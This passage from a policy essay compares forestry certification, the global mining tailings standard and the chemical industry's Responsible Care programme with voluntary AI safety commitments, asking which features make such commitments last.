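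Forestry and mining both developed industry-wide standards where governments had no common rule. In American forestry, campaigners and the industry backed separate schemes. Both schemes added requirements over time, but the campaigners' scheme added more, so the industry's did not catch up. In mining, a disaster led some of the largest companies to promise safer waste dams by fixed dates. A third of their dams did not fully comply in the year of the final deadline.

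### A label instead of a treaty

Governments at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro failed to agree on a binding forest convention. Many leading environmental groups then turned to certification, hoping it would do more for forests (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007, *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards*). In 1993 they joined timber traders and community organisations to found the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC).

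The FSC requires forest companies to conserve biodiversity, water and soils, obey environmental law and protect workers and communities. National and regional standards turn these broad aims into criteria auditors can check. Environmental, social and business members have equal shares of the vote, so companies can't rewrite the rules alone.

Cashore and colleagues call this kind of private standard "non-state market driven". According to slides published by the National Academies, its main features are that governments don't require companies to comply, someone verifies compliance, and the market provides the incentive. Companies that comply may get a higher price or access to certain customers. Campaigners can also organise boycotts of companies that refuse to join.

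Few people buy directly from logging companies, so campaigners pressured shops. Rainforest Action Network targeted Home Depot, the American home improvement chain, which promised in 1999 to stop selling wood from endangered forests and to favor certified wood.

Suppose a logging company sells 100,000 cubic metres of wood a year, and meeting the FSC's rules would add $4 to the cost of each, or $400,000 in total. One retailer buys a fifth of the wood, and those sales earn the company $25 per cubic metre, or $500,000. If the retailer will accept only FSC wood and the company can't find another buyer, joining is worth $100,000 a year.

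Now suppose the industry sets up its own scheme, which costs only $1 per cubic metre to follow. If the retailer accepts either label, the company will choose the cheaper one and save $300,000. A strict scheme therefore needs customers who will refuse wood with the rival label as well as wood with no label.

The American Forest & Paper Association, an industry group, set up the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in the mid-1990s as a rival to the FSC. Its standards resembled the FSC's in some respects but were more favourable to industrial forestry. In 1999 European forest owners founded what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which approves national schemes and later approved the SFI.

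The industry-backed schemes now cover more land than the FSC. In the mid-2020s the FSC certified roughly 160 million hectares and PEFC nearly 300 million, though many forests were certified under both. The FSC's total had been well above 200 million until 2022, when it stopped certifying wood from Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine. We can therefore infer little from that drop about whether its standard was too strict.

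### Both schemes added rules

Researchers have long disagreed about whether competition between private schemes raises or lowers standards. *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) found that many of these disagreements came from different ideas of what makes a standard strict. It separates three measures: the range of issues a standard covers, how far it prescribes what companies must do, and the level of performance it demands.

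For example, two schemes might both have a rule on logging beside streams, so they have the same scope on that issue. One requires companies to protect streams "as appropriate", while the other is more prescriptive and requires an uncut strip of a fixed width. If that strip has to be 30 metres wide instead of 10, the required level of performance is higher too.

Judge-Lord and colleagues compared the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) on 48 environmental and social issues in the United States, including the size of clearcuts and the protection of streams. The two schemes regulate about a third of the country's commercially harvested timberland. Both became more prescriptive over time, the FSC more than the SFI. The FSC's new requirements were also more likely to impose costs on companies, whereas many of the SFI's may have benefited them.

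The study's evidence on ratcheting is mixed. The SFI, the industry scheme, raised its standards without closing the gap with the FSC, and competition did not make the FSC's American rules less prescriptive. The SFI might have added fewer rules if the FSC had not existed, but the comparison can't establish that. It does suggest that a weaker rival tends to copy the cheaper requirements first. Similarly, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators sooner than rivals matched Anthropic's promise to pause.

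The FSC has made concessions elsewhere. It lets manufacturers label products that mix certified wood with wood from uncertified forests if the uncertified wood meets some basic conditions. In 2022 its members voted to open the scheme to certain plantations that had replaced natural forest between 1994 and 2020, if the companies repaired past harm. Greenpeace International, which helped found the FSC, had already let its membership lapse in 2018 because it thought the scheme was failing to protect forests consistently.

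### Strict or popular

If the founders of a private standard set strict rules, few companies may join, and those that do may already behave well. With lax rules, many companies may join without changing much.

Suppose there are 100 logging companies and each does 10 units of damage a year. A strict standard would prevent 6 units for each company that joins, and a lax one would prevent 1.

| Strategy | Members | Damage prevented per member | Total prevented |
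|---|---|---|---|
| Strict from the start | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Lax throughout | 70 | 1 | 70 |
| Lax at first, then tighter, and 40 members stay | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| Lax at first, then tighter, and 15 members stay | 15 | 4 | 60 |

Starting with a low standard and tightening it later works best here if enough members stay. The scheme has to keep at least 18 of its 70 members to do better than if it had not changed the standard. Members are more likely to stay if their customers have come to expect the label, but they may also vote to block the tightening.

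The FSC's experience in Russia before 2022 shows that a voluntary standard risks losing members when it tightens its rules. The FSC began requiring certified forests to keep at least 80 percent of their large, undisturbed areas in their natural state. Afterwards, logging concessions that contained such areas became less likely to get or keep certification than concessions that didn't. But there were signs that the rule helped conserve these areas within certified forests.

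Cashore and colleagues suggested that strategists should consider how a choice might help trigger a global "race to the top" later, not just whether it is appropriate today. A modest rule could be the better choice if it brings in companies that then have a reason to want stricter rules for everyone. They also argued that scholars had paid too little attention to how public policy helps make private standards effective.

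Governments later set a legal minimum for the timber trade. The United States banned trade in illegally logged wood in 2008, and a European ban took effect in 2013. These laws didn't require certification or set standards as broad as the FSC's, but they made it riskier to buy wood of unknown origin. That gave importers another reason to want suppliers whose wood they could trace, so market pressure wasn't the only reason certification spread.

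### The dam at Brumadinho

Mining companies grind up rock to extract metal and store the wet waste, called tailings, behind dams. In January 2019 a tailings dam owned by Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies, collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 272 people. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD, working for Vale, had certified the dam as stable.

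Investors had reason to worry about the rest of the industry. A pension fund with shares in twenty mining companies could own a small part of hundreds of dams, but at the time it had no easy way to find out where the dams were or how safe they were. A group led by the Church of England Pensions Board and Swedish public pension funds wrote to about 700 mining companies asking them to disclose their dams.

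According to *International Council on Mining and Metals releases tailings progress report*, three organisations then set up an independent process to write a common standard: the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), which represents large mining companies; the UN Environment Programme; and the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed network of investors. They launched the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management in August 2020, about 19 months after the collapse.

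ICMM's members promised to bring the dams whose failure could do the most harm into compliance by August 2023 and all the others by August 2025, regardless of how likely each was to fail. Ranking dangers by their consequences is sensible when they are hard to predict, and AI safety frameworks similarly concentrate on a few catastrophic harms.

The mining companies put their precautions in a shared document with deadlines, so outsiders could tell when a company was late. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced many of its precautions only in blog posts.

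Brazil also responded with a legal ban on the "upstream" design used at Brumadinho, in which a company raises a dam by building on the waste already stored behind it. Campaigners wanted the global standard to prohibit new upstream dams, but it does not ban the design. A company outside Brazil can therefore build one and still comply if it meets the standard's other requirements.

### Two thirds by the deadline

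Major companies fell short of full compliance at the first deadline, according to Sustainable Investor's *Mining on Journey to “Holistic” Approach to Tailings Management*. They also missed the second deadline. In 2025, 67 percent of the 836 facilities belonging to ICMM members were in full conformance, according to Creamer Media's *ICMM report shows full GISTM conformance lagging* (2025). The other 33 percent, about 276 facilities, were late and only in partial conformance. In Africa, 62 percent of 115 facilities were in full conformance.

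ICMM acknowledged that the work was taking longer than it had expected. A facility falls short of full conformance whether it misses one of the standard's 77 requirements or thirty, so the total doesn't show how many of the late dams are dangerous. The total also leaves out companies that don't belong to ICMM, which may be further behind.

These results still compare reasonably well with those of the AI companies after Seoul. A similar share of those companies met their deadline, but they only had to publish a document, whereas a mining company may have to reinforce an old dam or move people who live downstream.

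Some changes went beyond paperwork. In a paper on tailings management, Cartwright credits the standard with introducing board oversight, independent review and stronger technical roles, and with increasing investment in engineering and monitoring. These effects are plausible, but some companies would probably have improved their dams after Brumadinho without a common standard.

The bigger weakness is that the companies reported the 2025 figures themselves. ICMM and its two partners did not launch a body to oversee independent audits until January 2025, after the first deadline had passed and seven months before the second. GlobeNewswire's *New independent institute to drive and assess the implementation* (2025) describes the task of this body, the Global Tailings Management Institute, as overseeing the audit and certification of facilities against the standard.

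The institute was still working on its audit protocols in November 2026. It had planned a workshop in Denver on 8 November to report on its progress and hear from outsiders, but cancelled it six days beforehand without explanation. Fourteen organisations, including Oxfam and MiningWatch Canada, complained in an open letter, reproduced in Earthworks' *Civil Society Calls for Transparency and Independence* (2026). They asked the institute for a timetable and for rules establishing its independence from the mining industry.

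One cancelled workshop is weak evidence that the institute lacks independence. A more serious problem is that, more than six years after the standard appeared, investors still have no finished certification system for checking a company's claim of full conformance. The White House Accord carries a similar risk.

### Merging the mining standards

Mining companies also follow several standards that go beyond tailings to cover labour, pollution and human rights. In November 2023, ICMM, the Mining Association of Canada, the World Gold Council and the Copper Mark, which certifies metal producers, announced that they would combine their standards. The World Gold Council's *Collaboration underway to develop consolidated standard for responsible mining* (2023) gave the expected reach as 80 companies and about 700 operations.

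The partners argue that a single standard would be easier for buyers to understand and cheaper for companies to follow. In *Overview of the Copper Mark Standards* (Amster, 2026), the Copper Mark's chief operating officer also listed a less commercial aim, which was to respond to policymakers, especially in the European Union, who want to regulate mining or write their own standard. Regulators could build on a strong private standard, but the industry could use a weak one to argue that new laws are unnecessary.

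IISD's *From Voluntary to Binding* (2026) examines how governments have brought voluntary standards into public mining rules, with case studies from Brazil, Madagascar and Sweden. A company's voluntary promise can therefore become part of a legal minimum, and how well it is written then matters to everyone the law protects.

Critics think the draft Consolidated Mining Standard is too weak. One dispute is about Indigenous peoples' right to give or refuse free, prior and informed consent to a project on their land. The draft's "Good" performance tier encourages agreement, but if the two sides can't fully agree, the company has to "manage impacts responsibly". University of Colorado Boulder's *Indigenous Peoples and the Consolidated Mining Standard Initiative* (2025) objected that no tier requires a company to respect a community's decision about the project.

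As critics read the draft, a company could consult a community for a year, build the mine even though the community voted against it, limit the damage and still reach the "Good" tier. According to the Colorado analysis, this is well below the requirements of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's lender to private companies, and the Initiative for Responsible Mining Assurance (IRMA), a rival scheme.

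The second dispute is about who controls the standard. The Copper Mark, which is to oversee it, plans a 17-member governing body that balances power between commercial and non-commercial members. Public Citizen replied that balance is not enough if the members don't answer to the groups they are supposed to represent. At IRMA, each constituency elects its own board members.

In July 2025 a large coalition warned of a "rollback" in the governance plans and asked for a second public consultation on them (Business and Human Rights Centre, *Civil society coalition warns of rollback in CMSI governance framework*, 2025). The partners held another consultation from 8 October to 17 November that year (The Copper Mark, *Standard Development*), but it covered the draft standard, the audits and the claims companies could make, not the governance plans.

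Consultation improved the draft standard somewhat. In December 2025 the Business and Human Rights Centre (2025), which had criticised the first draft, acknowledged progress in the second. It still thought the standard fell short of international norms and the governance plans were flawed.

The partners had planned to publish the final text in mid-2026, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs, community organisations raise renewed concerns over proposed industry-backed mining audit scheme*, but they missed that date. In October the Copper Mark changed its name to Veramark, and Canadian Mining Journal's *Copper Mark becomes Veramark Assurance, broadens horizons* listed a "Veramark Global Mining standard", apparently the merged one, among upcoming launches.

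### A race to the bottom?

Whether the merger lowers standards depends on what each mine would otherwise have done. Obligations rise for a mine that followed no standard before joining the merged one, but fall for a mine that was preparing for an IRMA audit and chose the merged standard because it is easier. For a mine already certified by one of the four partners, they could rise or fall, depending on which rules survive the merger.

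IRMA's standard is demanding, with 428 requirements, 40 of them critical. Jardim (2026) reported in *Valterra Platinum's Unki mine completes first-ever IRMA renewal audit* that IRMA published its first renewal audit, of the Unki platinum mine in Zimbabwe, in September 2026. The mine reached the IRMA 75 level by substantially meeting all the critical requirements and scoring at least 75 percent in each of four areas.

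According to Bentham's *The Copper Mark introduces revised standard*, over 30 percent of the world's mined copper came from sites certified by the Copper Mark by 2024. The dilemma is the same as in forestry, since the scheme that critics consider stricter has audited far fewer mines.

In *The Risks Posed by the Consolidated Mining Standard Initiative* (2024), a joint briefing, Public Citizen and other groups warned carmakers and other purchasers about relying on the merged standard. A mine gains little from an easier certificate if carmakers insist on IRMA, but if they accept either standard, most mines will probably choose the easier one, as the logging company did in the earlier example.

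### Who could turn away an AI developer

AI has no certification scheme with a comparable hold on the market. The table compares the conditions that gave the private standards their force.

| Condition | Forestry | Mining | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can refuse | Retailers have many suppliers | Carmakers and metal exchanges can set conditions | Customers who want the strongest models have few suppliers |
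| Investors push for a common standard | Less important than retailers | Pension funds own shares across the industry | Some of the largest backers also sell computing power to developers |
| A stricter rival standard exists | FSC | IRMA | No audited equivalent |
| Outsiders can see compliance | Often, because logging leaves traces | Partly, because a dam's weakness may be internal | Rarely without the developer's permission |

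A shop that stops buying from one logging company can usually find similar wood elsewhere, but a software company that stops buying from the leading AI developers would have to use a weaker model than its competitors use. Governments are better placed to set conditions, because they buy a great deal and can apply the same ones to every supplier, but they too may want the most capable model for military or intelligence work.

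Metal producers face gatekeepers besides their customers. The London Metal Exchange, where companies trade copper and other metals, has responsible sourcing requirements, and according to Amster's slides, one of the Copper Mark's standards is an approved way to meet them. Cloud companies could do the same in AI by refusing to rent computing power to uncertified developers. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in leading developers, so refusing would put their own investments at risk.

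The investors who acted after Brumadinho had little reason to favour a careless mining company over a careful one, since they often owned shares in both. An investor whose money is mostly in one AI developer may prefer that it move faster than its rivals. That incentive could change as developers sell shares to the public. Pension funds can now buy shares in Anthropic, and they could ask it for the kind of disclosure they demanded from mining companies.

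Insurers could also refuse to cover an uncertified developer, or charge it more. They would need a rough estimate of how much a given safeguard reduces the expected loss, and there have been few large AI accidents to base one on. Some insurers have instead begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. That protects the insurers, but developers don't learn from it which safeguards would get them covered.

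Even a determined buyer or insurer would need a standard to insist on. AI companies can get certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and Anthropic has done so. But this standard mainly covers whether a company has suitable procedures. It doesn't set a capability threshold at which every developer must stop or add a particular safeguard. The AI Safety Index grades companies, but they can sell their products without a passing grade.

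Campaigners could write a strict standard for AI without waiting for the developers, as environmental groups did for forests. They would need the developers' permission to audit against it, just as FSC auditors need the owner's permission to inspect a private forest. But forest owners, unlike AI developers, had customers who gave them a reason to agree.

Outsiders can check compliance with some forestry rules without a company's permission, because satellites show where it has cleared trees. The safety of a mine-waste dam is harder to judge. Satellites can detect small movements of its surface, but the water pressure inside may matter more, and an inspector who measures that pressure can still reach the wrong conclusion, as happened at Brumadinho. An AI developer's compliance is even harder to check, because skipping a safety test may leave no trace outside the developer's own records, while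 a logging company that cuts too close to a stream leaves stumps for the next year's auditor to find.

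## Which features made commitments last

A commitment lasts if it keeps its force through revisions and the company continues to do what it requires. Retaining the text is not enough, because a company can keep a vague promise for decades without changing what it does. A promise that is easy to check, such as a rule against logging beside streams, where violations leave stumps, can still disappear at the next revision.

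A voluntary commitment seems more likely to last if someone outside the company can enforce it, or can check it and publish the result. It also seems more likely to last if it is specific and feasible, or if changing it requires notice or another body's consent. It seems likely to help, too, if the promised safeguard already exists, so the company has already paid for it, if rivals have made the same promise, or if regulation is a credible threat.

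Stillwater's contract with its Montana neighbours has nearly all of these features, so we can't tell from its survival which ones mattered. We can learn more from cases where one feature appears without the others.

### Enforcement without consent

California can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the penalty applies only to the current version. The developer can rewrite the framework and has up to 30 days afterwards to explain the change. In Montana, the neighbours can enforce the contract, and any change needs their written agreement. Most of the amendments have tightened it.

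Requiring a body's consent to change a commitment is a weak protection if that body has little reason to refuse. Anthropic's Board had to approve version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company still removed its pause commitment. The Montana groups have more reason to refuse because their members live downstream of the mines.

Advance notice gives outsiders time to object to a change, but they cannot block it. OpenAI, for example, must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes its safety committee's authority. There is no known case in which such notice stopped a developer from loosening a promise.

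Companies can still revise specific promises. Specific wording lets outsiders see when a company has fallen short, but it also makes clear exactly which rule the company could change. After Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, for example, it doubled the interval between rounds. Whether a company keeps a promise depends more on how feasible the promise is than on how specific it is. Most of the original Seoul signatories published a safety framework around the deadline.

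Twenty companies eventually joined the Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't control. Anthropic still dropped its own pause commitment, partly because it doubted that careful developers could rely on the others. Stillwater, a mining company, kept its contract even though other mining companies had urged it not to sign. Better water treatment costs money but doesn't lose a company customers to its rivals, whereas a pause in AI development might. A shared promise is therefore most useful when keeping it alone would put a company at a competitive disadvantage, but that is also when companies have the most reason to break it.

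### Thousands of chemical plants

The American chemical industry provides a larger test. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public came to distrust chemical companies in general. At the end of the 1980s, the American industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. Each company set its own pollution targets and assessed its own progress. A board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

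King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether members reduced their pollution faster than other companies. They used records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each plant's releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared the total with the amount expected from a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry that year.

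Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Neither of two sets of models showed that members improved faster than non-members after the programme began. In the first set, members improved more slowly. In the second, which allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap was not statistically significant, but the estimated effect of membership was based only on firms that joined or left during the period.

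Members' annual rate of improvement also rose less than non-members' after 1990, by less than 2 percentage points compared with about 11 in the firm-level estimates. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have shifted outside pressure onto companies that had not joined.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Responsible Care members also improved, but no more than companies that had made no commitment. The study's models explained little of the variation in improvement, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully than nonmembers. The study also left out other aims of Responsible Care, such as preparing for emergencies.

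King and Lenox thought poor performers could join for the reputation without doing the work, because the association did not punish them. They contrasted this with the nuclear industry, whose own safety institute had twice given its assessments to the federal regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. They concluded that private standards may need sanctions from "informed outsiders".

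### Compulsory audits of the wrong thing

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, required outside certification from 2005. This should have helped if the main problem was that nobody checked members' claims.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared program members' plants with other chemical plants before and after third-party certification was introduced, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) made a similar comparison for 1,136 facilities owned by 566 firms and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

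According to a 2013 draft of the emissions study, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, a company had to show auditors that it had a management system for setting goals and measuring progress, but the standard did not set a level of emissions. A plant could therefore pass the audit while polluting more than its neighbours. Critics cited in the draft also doubted the threat of expulsion, since the association had never expelled a member for non-compliance.

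Certifying management systems may still be useful in some cases despite these results. There can be a small benefit even when the average effect is statistically insignificant. Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies of ISO 14001, the environmental standard on which the chemical industry modelled its certification. Both found that certified facilities reduced pollution more than uncertified ones.

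Responsible Care may also have added less over time because the law came to require more of the same activities. According to Vidovic and colleagues, government rules covered 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent in 2002. Non-members had to follow those rules too, so some of the difference between members and non-members may have disappeared before certification began.

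Responsible Care has lasted for more than 35 years. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) says nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits. It also reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017, but does not compare them with non-members. The programme may have lasted partly because most companies can adopt the procedures it asks for without having to reach a particular result.

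The White House Accord could have a similar result for AI, because an auditor might confirm that a developer has controls without measuring how often they fail.

### Watched more than threatened

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied whether companies that promised regulators they would look for their own violations followthrough on that promise. They used data on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment.

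This finding concerns the conditions under which voluntary promises lead to action, and it doesn't show that penalties are unimportant. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* reports considerable evidence that large penalties improve compliance. Short thinks activists can also help by providing additional scrutiny. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises, which led Short and Toffel to conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

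In a companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then inspected them less closely. They found strong evidence of both effects among facilities with clean records, but none among those with worse records.

The facilities in both studies already had to obey pollution law, and they promised to find and report violations of it. An AI developer, by contrast, largely writes the standard it promises to follow. The studies therefore give little reason to expect the same results where there is no legal minimum, but they do suggest that voluntary promises work least well on the companies that most need to change.

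Two attorneys general got OpenAI to accept safety terms because they could have opposed its restructuring. This shows that a threat can produce a promise, but promises made under threat may need closer supervision afterwards, which complicates the case for threatening regulation. It is too early to tell whether OpenAI will keep these terms as well as it would have kept promises it chose freely, because the public can't see most of what the company does under them.

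### Safeguards that already exist

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite suggests that companies keep the safeguards they have built and cut the ones they have only promised. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. It may change the details, but the filters must remain at least as robust as those it first deployed. The stronger protections intended for later models mostly became recommendations to the industry.

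Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how the filters became part of the company's routine. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep their running costs low. Other staff handled complaints about blocked harmless requests, decided who could have an exemption, and made sure that outside platforms ran the same protections. Removing the filters now would disrupt many teams.

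The next level, ASL-4, never reached that stage. Karnofsky thought it would require protecting models against state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years. He saw no plausible way to do that without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could try measures that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

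A company has less financial reason to abandon a safeguard once it has built it, because it can no longer save the construction cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $60 million to build and $4 million a year to run, and the company would lose $30 million in business and reputation by abandoning it. Over five years, abandoning it before construction saves $80 million, far more than the company would lose. Abandoning it after construction saves only $20 million, so the company keeps it. But if the safeguard cost $10 million a year to run, abandoning it after construction would save $50 million, and the company would do better to switch it off.

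Existing safeguards should therefore last best when they need few resources to run. OpenAI's monitoring is a harder test of this than most safeguards because it needs so much extra computing power. It was still running in November 2026, but OpenAI had expanded it only a few months earlier.

Longer-running examples include Stillwater's 2005 promise on water treatment, which covered results the company was already achieving, and the chemical industry's audits, which have continued for about two decades. By contrast, OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July 2026, while the framework the team was responsible for remained in force. A company may find it easier to reassign people than to remove equipment its products depend on.

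Promises about future safeguards don't always weaken. Mining companies missed their deadlines for safer waste dams, but the standard still requires them to finish the work. Stillwater accepted new duties as nitrogen levels rose. In both cases, no company could rewrite the text alone. Future promises seem most likely to weaken when the company that must pay for the safeguard also controls the wording.

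Feasibility could also explain part of the pattern. Companies tend to build the easier safeguards first, so the ones they haven't built may be the hardest. Anthropic's record fits both explanations. In 2025 it dropped a promise to define its next safety level early, although this required decisions more than expensive equipment. But in 2026 it met its goal of finding more jailbreaks than its outside testers, even though the method didn't exist when it set the goal and its policy didn't make the goal a hard commitment.

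A company may be most tempted to weaken a promise just before it has to build the safeguard, when it has a clearer idea of what that will take. Shortly before Anthropic released the first model that needed its ASL-3 security standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude model theft by sophisticated employees with authorised access. Karnofsky says that some people at the company had expected the standard to stop even those employees, which he thought unrealistic in the time available, while others had expected less.

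If the pattern holds, voluntary commitments will protect people better against dangers that companies have already prepared for than against larger future ones. One remedy is to make a company pay early for part of a future safeguard. The Ekati agreement, for example, provides for a fund to close the diamond mine. A similar fund could pay for AI security, though it wouldn't help with a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build.

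### Seven features compared

| Feature | A case that supports it | A case that counts against it | How much it seems to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside party can enforce the promise | Stillwater's neighbours can use arbitration and the courts | California can enforce a developer's framework, but the developer can rewrite it | A lot, if the company can't change the terms alone |
| An outsider can check it and publish | At Ekati, an independent watchdog has monitored the mine since 1997 | The AI Safety Index publicised weaker pause commitments, but Anthropic had apparently not restored its own by November 2026 | Mostly by exposing failures |
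| The safeguard already exists | Anthropic kept its ASL-3 filters when it dropped its pause commitment | OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team | A lot, especially if the safeguard is cheap to run |
| The promise is specific and feasible | Most original Seoul signatories published frameworks | Anthropic doubled its testing interval after missing it by three days | It helps companies comply but doesn't prevent revision |
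| Changes need notice or another body's consent | Stillwater needs its neighbours' written agreement | Anthropic's Board approved the 2026 rewrite | A lot, if the body is independent and has reason to refuse |
| Rivals have made the same promise | Mining companies still share a standard for waste dams | Anthropic dropped its pause commitment despite the Seoul pledge | Little without enforcement |
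| Regulation is a credible threat | OpenAI accepted terms that two attorneys general wanted | Chemical companies expected stricter rules, but Responsible Care members improved no faster than others | More in obtaining promises than in keeping them |

The evidence is strongest for commitments that outsiders can enforce and that can't be changed without outsiders' consent. That conclusion rests heavily on Stillwater, a famous success that started with neighbours who could challenge its permits. A promise of the same form might be weaker if the outside party had less money or a different interest.

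King's own research led him to a partly similar list. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, evaluate compliance impartially, and have forums for negotiating new rules. The forums matter because a programme that never changes can also fail.

### When a lasting promise is a mistake

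Karnofsky objects to judging commitments by how hard they are to change. A rigid promise makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company anticipated the future correctly, but can make it harder to do the right thing if it guessed wrong. Developers understand future models poorly, so some of their guesses will be wrong.

Karnofsky gives an example from Anthropic's work on ASL-3 security, which put a lot of effort into limiting how much data could leave the company's network, to make a model's weights harder to steal. He considers it a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from many small improvements that would have made the company safer overall. A promise to prevent one kind of theft can keep staff working on that problem after another has become more urgent.

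A rigid promise can also preserve a mistaken threshold. If Anthropic was right to relax its 2023 threshold for self-replication, a promise it couldn't change would have made it waste effort on a lesser danger.

The threat of an expensive consequence can also distort how a company judges its own models. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund share Karnofsky's concern that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Even if an outside evaluator made that decision, a company could influence it by choosing which evidence to share.

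These are good objections to badly designed commitments, but they don't show that softer ones work as well. Karnofsky's best example of the policy changing Anthropic's behaviour is the ASL-3 filters, which he doubts the company would have made so robust without something like the policy. Anthropic did that work while the pause commitment was still in force. He argues that embarrassment at missing a public standard can be enough to motivate a company. The jailbreak-finding goal is some evidence for this, but it is only one goal. Responsible Care let companies move "at the pace that's right for them", and its members improved no faster than non-members.

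Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits. He thinks it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but not hard to change every policy. But outsiders can't easily see a company's reasons, and a company that weakens a promise to save money can usually offer a respectable safety argument as well. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic's requirements had changed somewhat "when inconvenient". A presumption against weakening promises at least makes a company produce evidence when it has the most to gain from weakening them.

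A company that wants to remain free to revise its safety policy should not take credit for being bound by it. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was an explicit commitment. A flexible policy may be wise, but people should trust it less in advance than they would a contract.

A promise can be hard to weaken without being hard to change. Suppose a developer has promised to use a particular filter, and its engineers invent one that stops more attacks and blocks fewer harmless requests. Requiring outside approval for every change would make customers wait for the better filter. If only weakening the promise required approval, the developer could switch as soon as tests showed that the new filter was at least as strong.

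Anthropic's clause on its ASL-3 protections works roughly like this, except that the company itself decides whether a replacement is as strong.

Someone still has to decide which changes count as weakening. Anthropic's 2026 change tightened its biological threshold in one respect and loosened it in another. Correcting an overcautious threshold also weakens it, even when the correction is right, so the company needs a way to argue for the change, such as publishing its evidence in advance and asking an independent body to rule. The old promise would stay in force until the ruling, as Stillwater's water plans do when the two sides disagree. The ruling would have to come within weeks to keep up with new models.
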